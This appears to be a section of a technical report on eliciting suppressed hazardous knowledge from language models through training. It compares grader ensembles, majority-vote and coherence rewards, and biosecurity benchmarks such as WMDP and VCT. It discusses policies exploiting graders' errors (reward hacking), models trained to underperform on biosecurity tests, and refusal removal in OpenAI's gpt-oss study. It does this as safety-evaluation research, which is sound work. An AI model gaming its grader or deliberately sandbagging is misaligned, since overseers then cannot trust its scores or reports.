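Hazardous subjects often have no equivalent of Wikipedia for an evaluator to use as a validator. A language model could serve as the validator instead, but then the policy could exploit the validator's false acceptances, and the critic could earn rewards by objecting to correct claims that the validator wrongly rejects. Random verdicts are an extreme case, and a fairly knowledgeable validator would do better, but the critic only selects which claim to check and can't supply the information needed to check it.

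A critic may still save experts some time, because an expert can check one disputed claim faster than a whole procedure. This would help most in a final review of a few hundred answers, since a training run can need tens of thousands of checks.

### What the extra checks cost

If a training run produces 80,000 answers, one grader makes 80,000 judgements and three make 240,000. A method like RLAC needs 80,000 outside checks to score the policy, plus the compute to run and train the critic. If each answer contained 35 facts, checking every fact would take about 2.8 million checks. In the eight-sentence experiment with Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues used about 77,000 checks with the critic and 439,000 without it.

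Ensembles can be made to use fewer resources, but some of the methods may make them less useful. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles need extra memory and computation even when their members are only small add-ons to one large model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce resource use, such as giving one model several scoring layers or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Members that share most of their parameters probably share more errors, given that Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining members separately, which takes the most computation, worked best.

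Using a different kind of grader can save much more money. Jev made all 5,003 judgements for about six cents, while the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using Jev first and passing only its uncertain verdicts to a language model. On most test sets, this cut the cost by more than half without losing accuracy. But with the cheaper language models as backup, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader.

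### Testing with a held-out grader

An evaluator could instead keep one grader out of training and use it only to test the finished policy. The policy has had no chance to adapt to this *held-out grader*, but the grader's approval is independent evidence only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training graders.

In the invented example, suppose two of the graders provide the reward and the third is held out. If the graders' errors are independent, the held-out grader accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers that get past the other two. If the errors are shared, so that a fifth of all wrong answers get past all three graders, that share rises to 95 percent. Suppose also that half the answers accepted in training are correct, and that the held-out grader accepts all of these. Its approval would then raise the chance that an answer is correct from 50 to 77 percent with independent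 errors, but only to 51 percent with shared errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed this problem when they evaluated their policies with a larger reward model that was not used in the optimisation but had been trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Even a grader with separate training can miss an exploit, as GPT-4.1 did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

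The result may also depend on which grader the evaluator holds out. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out graders from different model families. The graders' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. A policy could have appeared to improve under one grader but not the other.

A held-out grader's rejection is more informative than its approval. If it rejects many answers that the training graders accepted, at least one grader is wrong, and an expert can read those answers to find out which.

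## Can agreement between answers stand in for correctness?

Adding graders helps less than it should because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. A *consistency reward* doesn't need a second model because it scores the policy on how much its own answers or labels agree. The reasoning is that a model's answers will agree if it has the relevant knowledge and vary if it is guessing, because a question such as the sum of a hexagon's angles has one right answer and many wrong ones.

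### Three kinds of agreement

In a *majority vote*, the training program asks the policy the same question several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification. If each of N answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, then for an odd N

chance that the majority is right = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

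where k runs from (N + 1)/2 to N and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. When p is 60 percent, a majority of 11 answers is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. When p is 40 percent and the wrong answers are all the same, the figures are 25 and 2 percent, so voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes.

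A policy earns a rewording reward by giving the same answer when a question is reworded. The reward is meant to discourage answers that depend on phrasing instead of knowledge. Refusals often depend on phrasing, as they did with OpenAI's o3. But the policy would earn the same reward for refusing both versions of a question as for answering both, so this reward alone does not encourage it to reveal anything.

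A reward for logical consistency compares a model's answers to related questions. If a model says that 91 is prime and also that 7 times 13 is 91, at least one of those answers is wrong. Comparing answers this way can expose even a mistake that the model makes every time. However, someone has to know how the questions are related, and a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

### Five votes against three

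Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because the slow half of the trip takes twice as long. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and get 45. The policy answers ten times, and the misconception wins the vote:

| Answer | Samples | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 5 | +1 | −0.65 |
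| 40 km/h | 3 | −1 | +1.53 |
| Other numbers | 2 | −1 | −0.65 |

Training makes the correct answer, 40, less likely and the misconception, 45, more likely. If 45 remains the majority answer and the KL coefficient β is 0.2, as in earlier examples, the best policy raises agreement with the majority from 50 to 99.3 percent and lowers accuracy from 30 to 0.4 percent.

This outcome isn't certain at the start. If the ten samples reflect the policy's actual answer probabilities, the answer 40 would get more votes than the answer 45 in about 18 percent of fresh groups of ten. But each time an answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely to win again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

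Rewording the question would probably not help here, because a policy that averages the speeds of a car will do the same for a train. Checking for logical consistency could help if the evaluator also asked how long the round trip takes when the town is 60 km away. The answer is three hours for 120 km, which contradicts an average of 45 km/h. Training might remove the contradiction by correcting the speed, or it might teach the policy to say, wrongly, that the trip takes two hours and 40 minutes.

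### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a majority-vote reward. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems roughly matched that of training with the correct answers. On all three, its best accuracy was about twice what it had been before this training.

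The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy rose at first about as fast as with an answer key, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply, while the run with the answer key kept improving. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The outputs had become strings of nearly random text, each followed by the same final answer whatever the question. A policy that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the maximum majority-vote reward. Rentschler and Roberts's self-grading policy also collapsed while its reward rose.

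Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by holding out 1 percent of the problems with their correct answers.
- They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. This stabilised training and gave similar accuracy.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse well beyond the usual point. Choosing the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself worked without any correct answers.

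These remedies are harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. Stopping training when accuracy peaks requires an answer key. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several test sets, so a harmless set might show when to stop, but all of those sets were mathematics. If a model mostly refuses, fixed labels taken from its answers would mostly be refusals. The questions on which a model's answers agree most may not be the ones that test rare expertise.

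Refusals also complicate the vote. If they count as answers, they will win most of the votes taken, and training will reinforce them. Shafayat and colleagues excluded any response without a readable final answer. Under that rule, a single answer among nine refusals would win the vote even if it was wrong.

Small question sets seem to make collapse less likely. When the team trained on 30 competition problems, the policy settled on one answer to nearly every problem and then stopped changing, while its accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent it. An evaluator with a few dozen hazardous questions might therefore avoid collapse, but the policy would still settle on whichever answer to each question was most common.

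### When wrong votes cancel out

The speed example treats each question separately, but training combines many questions in every update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why majority voting works as well as it does. They found that less than 1 percent of an update's effect on the policy's output for a question came from that question's own answers, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. A wrong vote on the speed question would therefore do little harm if most other votes were right and the remaining wrong ones pushed the policy in unrelated directions.

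To test this, the team calculated the update that different rewards would produce from the same answers, and compared its direction with the update from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one. The results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the answer key's update |
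|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key with errors that follow a rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key with more errors that follow the rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.982 |

The rule reversed the reward for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. Random mistakes left the direction intact, but systematic mistakes at the same rate nearly ruined it. Majority voting had a value of about 1 on all five models tested, which came from two model families. These values are estimates, so sampling error can push them slightly above 1.

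The two rewards produced similar updates but not equally good models. After 20 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of single answers to new problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority voting and 26.2 with the answer key. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with voting and to 84.5 percent with the answer key. Voting thus mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably. It also corrected some wrong majority answers, including 13 of 66 on the hardest problems, about three times as many as chance would explain. This suggests that a majority-vote reward brings out what a model usually gets right better than what it gets right only occasionally.

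These results are consistent with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues followed their runs for only 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), whereas accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. They also found that errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and their theory predicts that systematic errors, such as giving the same final answer to every question, will not cancel out. The two studies do disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the correct update.

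Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when questions invite the same misconception. For example, if every training question involved two speeds, a policy that averages them would be wrong in the same way each time. Questions about a narrow subject, such as one hazardous technique, could easily invite the same false assumption.

The policy's earlier training matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models improved on new problems in mathematics and science, which their training text covered well, even when the reward came from their own outputs. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on problems about graphs, which training text seldom covers. The models that failed usually reached their maximum reward early. When trained on eight problems with correct answers, for example, a Llama model reached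 its maximum in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a standard mathematics test, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7. A reward that rises very quickly is therefore a reason for suspicion. An evaluator often can't predict whether a policy will improve or fail, because the test is partly meant to find out how much the policy has read about the hazardous subject.

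### Labels that fit together

Majority voting compares answers to a single question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which instead looks for labels that fit together across a whole set of questions. ICM gives a model a list of claims and finds a true or false label for each, without any correct labels to start from.

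The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ ln P(label of claim i, given all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. The program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The constant α sets the weight of this sum relative to contradictions.

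For example, four claims might be that a hexagon's angles add up to 720 degrees, that a hexagon's add up to 900, that a pentagon's add up to 540, and that a pentagon's add up to 720. If the labels are true, false, true and false, a model that knows geometry can work out the rule and might give each hidden label a probability of 90 percent. The log probabilities then sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels are true, false, false and true, they follow no rule the model knows, so it might give each one 50 percent, for a sum of −2.77.

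Labelling all four claims true would also be very predictable, but the logical term rules this out. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, so this labelling creates a contradiction for each shape.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
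2. It picks another claim, favouring those with a logical connection to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ / T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
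5. It repeats the process, sometimes returning to claims it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82 percent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 21 percent chance after 1,000 rounds. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

The team then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and measured their accuracy on new claims:

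| Task | Trained on benchmark or human labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The first column uses the benchmark's correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca it uses one person's judgement per pair, while the test labels are the majority judgement of four people. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant because the benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama evidently had enough knowledge to tell these from the truth, and ICM elicited it. An 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with ICM than with the correct labels. The team could not check whether Llama's training text contained the benchmarks.

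ICM also worked on a task that people do badly, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. The model reached 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with about 60 percent for the human annotators. This is encouraging for subjects where few experts can supply the answers.

ICM can only find distinctions that are already salient to the model. To show this, the team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Facts about pathogens are less arbitrary than this preference, but the model may still group claims about them by something other than truth.

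Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did much better with ICM's labels, perhaps because these were closer to what the models already treated as correct. If so, ICM's remaining errors may be answers that the model also treats as correct, and neither it nor a closely related model would easily detect them.

To use ICM in a test of suppressed knowledge, an evaluator would have to turn its labels into a reward. The team did something similar with a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, training a reward model on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and then using it to train an assistant. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. As with multiple-choice tests, a high score on labelling doesn't show that a model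 could write out the information unaided.

### Three stress tests and two hopes

Standard benchmarks may make such methods look better than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder tests for several methods that find truth without labels. Because ICM takes too much compute, the paper instead tests a related method in which a model labels examples, is shown those labels, and labels the examples again. It also tests linear probes on the model's activations. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in which a claim and its opposite receive opposite scores.

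The first stress test added a distraction unrelated to correctness. Each item was a mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution, plus a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that the damage depends on how salient the distraction is to the model.

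A more natural distraction had a similar effect. The team used the methods to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Every method except ensembles of one type of probe produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A rewording reward could discourage the policy from following the professor if some versions of the question left out the sentence about the professor. If every version included it, the policy could consistently give the professor's answer even when it was wrong.

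The second test changed the mix of training examples. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, all the methods but one scored at most 0.75. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The remaining method, a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one number is larger than another, scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance didn't always lower scores. In mathematics, the unsupervised probes did much worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong.

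The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions. The team measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50 percent would mean the method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. No method without labels for the task reached 60 percent, although some separated right from wrong solutions well. If the same failure occurred in a hazardous subject, guesses would look as certain as knowledge.

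Combining many unsupervised predictors helped in some tests, as did adding correct labels from an easier task, but neither was reliable. With the unbalanced command sequences, the probe trained on number comparisons did better alone than when the team combined it with an unsupervised method. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

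### Does agreement add anything to a grader's score?

An evaluator could reward answers that both satisfy a grader and win a majority vote. How much the vote adds depends on why the grader was wrong. In a hypothetical example, a grader has accepted 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 30 are common misconceptions and 20 contain invented details. When asked again, the policy repeats a correct answer or a misconception 90 percent of the time, but repeats an invented answer only 20 percent of the time.

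Keeping only the repeated answers leaves 45 correct ones, 27 misconceptions and 4 inventions, which raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 59 percent. That share would have risen to 82 percent if all 50 wrong answers had been inventions, and stayed at 50 percent if they had all been misconceptions.

Models trained on similar text tend to learn the same misconceptions. When the policy and the grader share a misconception, the policy's consistency adds little evidence beyond the grader's approval. Consistency is more useful for detecting invented details, such as a temperature, which may look plausible in each answer but vary between answers.

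Some evidence suggests that majority votes and graders make different mistakes. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, the reward model's errors pushed the policy in the same direction across questions, while the majority vote's errors did not. But the experiment used mathematics, which these models know well, and the vote was usually right.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compare a grader with a majority vote more directly in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained the grader from a 14-billion-parameter model without using correct answers, then used it to guide and choose among as many as 256 attempts at each mathematics problem. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, this was up to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The grader added much less for larger policies. An evaluator testing a highly capable policy may likewise gain little, if the grader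 has little knowledge that the policy lacks.

Agreement is also stronger evidence of correctness before training rewards it, because the policy has no particular incentive to repeat the same invented detail. Once training rewards agreement, the policy can learn to give one invented detail every time, and agreement no longer separates inventions from facts. Measuring agreement on the original model, or on answers it gave before the consistency reward began, avoids this problem, but misconceptions can still produce agreement on wrong answers.

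### Procedures with many steps

Majority voting is simple when each response ends in a number, because a program can extract the numbers and count them. But two correct descriptions of a procedure seldom match word for word. They may divide the work into different steps or use different units, so a judge has to decide whether they agree. If the judge is another language model, the reward is again exposed to a model's errors.

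Small differences between responses also add up. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and each response has an independent 90 percent chance of matching the most common version of each step. Only about 12 percent of responses will match at every step, or about one in a group of ten. There may then be no majority to reward, even though the policy is fairly consistent on each step.

Voting on each step separately can produce a procedure that doesn't work. A baker can use a little yeast and let the dough rise overnight, or use more yeast and let it rise for an hour. If most recipes in a group use little yeast but most of the rising times are short, the vote selects little yeast and a short rise, and the loaf comes out flat. The logical rule that ICM used for short answers fails here too, because two different recipes can both be right. Wen and colleagues note that detailed consistency between examples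 is hard to define, and they relied on very simple rules.

Vague text avoids most of these conflicts. "Let the dough rise until it is ready" is compatible with both recipes. A reward for agreement could therefore push a policy towards general advice, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward for factual accuracy led to summaries with fewer numbers. Agreement would then increase while the answers revealed less.

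Gadetsky and colleagues designed their grader to find the first wrong step in a solution, because comparing only the end results would leave the steps unchecked. The grader judges several solutions together and learns from the probabilities that a language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. As with ICM, judging solutions together could produce a falsely high score when they all received the same label, so the team had to correct for this.

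On solutions to school mathematics problems, the grader reached an F1 score of 58.3 percent, compared with 49.8 percent when the same language model judged each solution separately. The F1 score here combines accuracy on solutions with and without an error. On the hardest set of olympiad-level problems, the figures were 39.8 and 26.6 percent. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the grader as a reward, two policies specialised in mathematics finished training with no sign of reward hacking, but a general-purpose policy learned to exploit it. A matching grader trained on human labels for each step failed within 50 training steps on one of the specialised policies. These results make step-by-step consistency look more promising than a simple vote, but a model can often check a mathematical step by reasoning from the earlier ones, whereas the right temperature for a laboratory step usually can't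 be worked out that way.

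## What can benchmarks with answer keys confirm?

Different graders can make the same errors, and a model can consistently give the same false answer. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions used to compare models, provides an outside check if it has an answer key. The evaluator tests the policy on it before and after training, and keeps its questions and answers out of the training run. A program compares the policy's choices with the key, so fluent writing doesn't raise the score.

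An evaluator can detect smaller changes on a test with more questions. Suppose a policy takes a 107-question geometry test before and after training. After training, it correctly answers 10 questions it had missed before but misses 4 it had answered correctly, so its score rises by 5.6 percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement. On a test with 1,520 questions, the same rates would give 142 gains and 57 losses, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

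### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They built it because developers' own tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm, and because they wanted to measure *unlearning*, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Other researchers have since used WMDP questions as a stand-in task.

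Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The paper reports 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 are on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Jang and colleagues report that the public dataset has 3,668.

Anyone can download WMDP, so it has to leave out the most dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover nearby knowledge instead, such as a precursor or a single component. Questions that experts flagged as sensitive were removed, and 122 of the removed biology questions became a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge, although two models are a small sample.

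Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score holds only if the model answers as well as it can. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to underperform on biosecurity tasks had the knowledge and scored badly anyway.

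### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical skill at solving laboratory problems. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

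Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, including 107 without images.

Answers in the usual format are harder to guess than WMDP's. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Random selection would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten.

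Human virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions that SecureBio matched to their declared expertise. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts often gave different answers. SecureBio therefore interprets a high model score as a sign that the model can identify the experts' consensus, which it may have absorbed from scattered texts.

Access to the test is more limited than access to WMDP. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major laboratories share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

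### Do the tests still separate strong models?

On the original VCT, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in 2025, higher than 94 percent of the virologists on matched questions. Newer models have passed it:

| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | Original | 22.1% |
| o3 | Original | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Original | 52.0% |
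| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | Original | about 54% |
| Virologists | Revised, text only | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Revised, text only | 50.5% |
| Beam | Revised, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Revised, text only | 56.4% |

The Opus score comes from TakeoverBench, the GPT-5.5 score from SecureBio, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The results on the revised version come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's open-weight Beam model with twelve other open models. The two versions contain different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

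The original test still separates models from different years, such as o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which score about ten points apart. It is less useful for ranking the current leaders. The six best open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 50.5 and 56.4 percent, a difference of about six questions out of 107. It is also unclear how much higher models could score, because SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. If the key is wrong on some of these, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100 percent.

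WMDP's biology questions leave even less room for stronger models to score higher. Yi-34B, an open model that was small by today's standards, scored 76.3 percent on them in 2024. Reflection AI measured Beam's biological knowledge with four SecureBio tests instead. But WMDP can still distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't, which matters more for a before-and-after comparison than ranking the strongest models. Unlearning lowered Yi-34B's biology score to 30.9 percent, close to guessing, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only about four points.

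SecureBio's World-Class Biology, a 96-question test of rare expert knowledge, separates strong models better. SecureBio reports 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5. In Reflection AI's comparison, Kimi K3 led the open models with 47.9 percent and Beam scored 37.9 percent, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14 percent.

But World-Class Biology requires written answers, so it still needs a model grader. Reflection AI used a majority vote of three models. These graders had experts' explanations and rubrics, which should have helped considerably, but all three were also among the thirteen models being tested, so they graded their own answers too.

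### Four patterns

An evaluator who has both a grader's score and a benchmark score can compare how they change during training:

| Grader's score | Benchmark score | Most likely explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training brought out knowledge | Training taught the answers, or the two scores rose for different reasons |
| Rises | Stays flat | Grader exploitation | The benchmark had already measured the knowledge before training |
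| Stays flat | Rises | The grader rejects correct answers | The policy got better at the test's format |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Ignorance or a failed run | The model is withholding knowledge on both |

When both scores rise, the evaluator also has to compare how much they rose. Models A and B, the two invented geometry students from earlier, each gained more than 50 points from their grader. But on a similar written test with an answer key, Model A would gain about 40 points and Model B only 9.

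Refusals can also distort the benchmark score, which is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of a test and gets half of the rest right, for a score of 20 percent. After training, it answers every question and gets 30 percent right. Its score has risen ten points, but its accuracy on attempted questions has fallen from 50 to 30 percent. The newly attempted questions may be harder, or training may have damaged some of the model's knowledge. Comparing the model's earlier and later answers on the questions it attempted both times would help distinguish these explanations.

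SecureBio found such refusal rates on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. SecureBio therefore also reports accuracy excluding refusals, while Reflection AI counts refusals as wrong answers on this test and on VCT.

If the grader's score rises but the benchmark score doesn't, the interpretation depends on the benchmark score before training. Epifantsev and colleagues found that small models could pick the right option on questions they usually refused to answer in writing. A multiple-choice benchmark would have measured that knowledge before training. If training then taught the model to write correct answers, the grader's score would rise and the benchmark score would not. A high, flat benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether the written answers are correct. Grader exploitation is more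 likely if the benchmark score starts near the level of guessing and stays there, provided the model is trying on the benchmark.

The evaluator can often resolve this by giving the model the benchmark questions without the options and marking its written answers against the key. SecureBio designed VCT to work in either format. WMDP questions would need more care, because some may make no sense without their options.

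If the benchmark score rises but the grader's score does not, the grader may be rejecting correct answers. Training would not normally reinforce rejected answers, so the improvement probably came from training on other questions or from the policy becoming less reluctant to answer in general. The policy may also have learned to give its answers in the required form.

If neither score moves, a high benchmark score shows that the model had relevant knowledge and that training failed to bring it out in writing. A low benchmark score could result from ignorance, withholding or a failed run, and the evaluator has to use the other checks described earlier to tell these apart.

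### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to use such tests before a release. The team tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss after training it further. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused unsafe requests, and other versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported only how often the released version refused such requests.

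They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold in both subjects. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3. They also used human experts' scores where they had them.

The results for the version trained on biology were:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
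|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

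Refusals can hide much of a model's knowledge on questions that require long written answers. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on these because it refused, while the trained version scored above the experts' roughly 20 percent. The trained version still did not match experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training on that skill. The 80th-percentile expert scored 54 percent on that test.

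In cybersecurity, the researchers used contests in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. Training improved the score on professional-level contests slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. The researchers also built simulated computer networks that required a longer series of steps. No model solved any of them without hints.

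The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so training had no refusals to remove. In biology, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to better use of a web browser. Only removing refusals can reveal suppressed knowledge. A model that finds an answer on the web may be just as useful to an attacker, but it hasn't shown that it already knew the answer.

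A comparison with o4-mini also helps show whether gpt-oss had much biological knowledge to suppress. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some other biological text in gpt-oss's training data. The training text for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, had not been reduced in this way. Once both models had been trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on the biology tests, so the reduction seems to have removed little of the knowledge these tests measure.

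The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers hadn't given the rival open models comparable training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they warned that their training data was limited and that better tools might have raised gpt-oss's scores.

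o3 is no longer a good yardstick for the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol has passed it by about ten points on VCT, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High. The finding that gpt-oss fell short of High doesn't depend on o3 remaining a leading model. The comparison with other open models does need updating for each new release. Wallace and colleagues foresaw a problem with relying on it alone, since a series of releases could each add very little and together reach a dangerous level.

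### What a high score leaves out

A high score for choosing answers may not carry over to longer tasks. Beam scored 61 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison. It ranked eleventh on two tasks that required many steps of using software to design and check a solution. Each task had only ten test cases, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but Beam clearly wasn't among the best models at applying knowledge.

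A test's format can also produce score gains. The VCT instructions showed models an answer template with a dollar sign marking where their letters should go. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. Otherwise, a policy that learned during training to drop the sign would have gained points without learning or revealing any virology.

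All-or-nothing scoring can also make a modest improvement look large. If a question has six statements and a model judges each correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right 53 percent of the time. If its accuracy on single statements rises five points, to 95 percent, its score on such questions rises about 20 points, to 74 percent.

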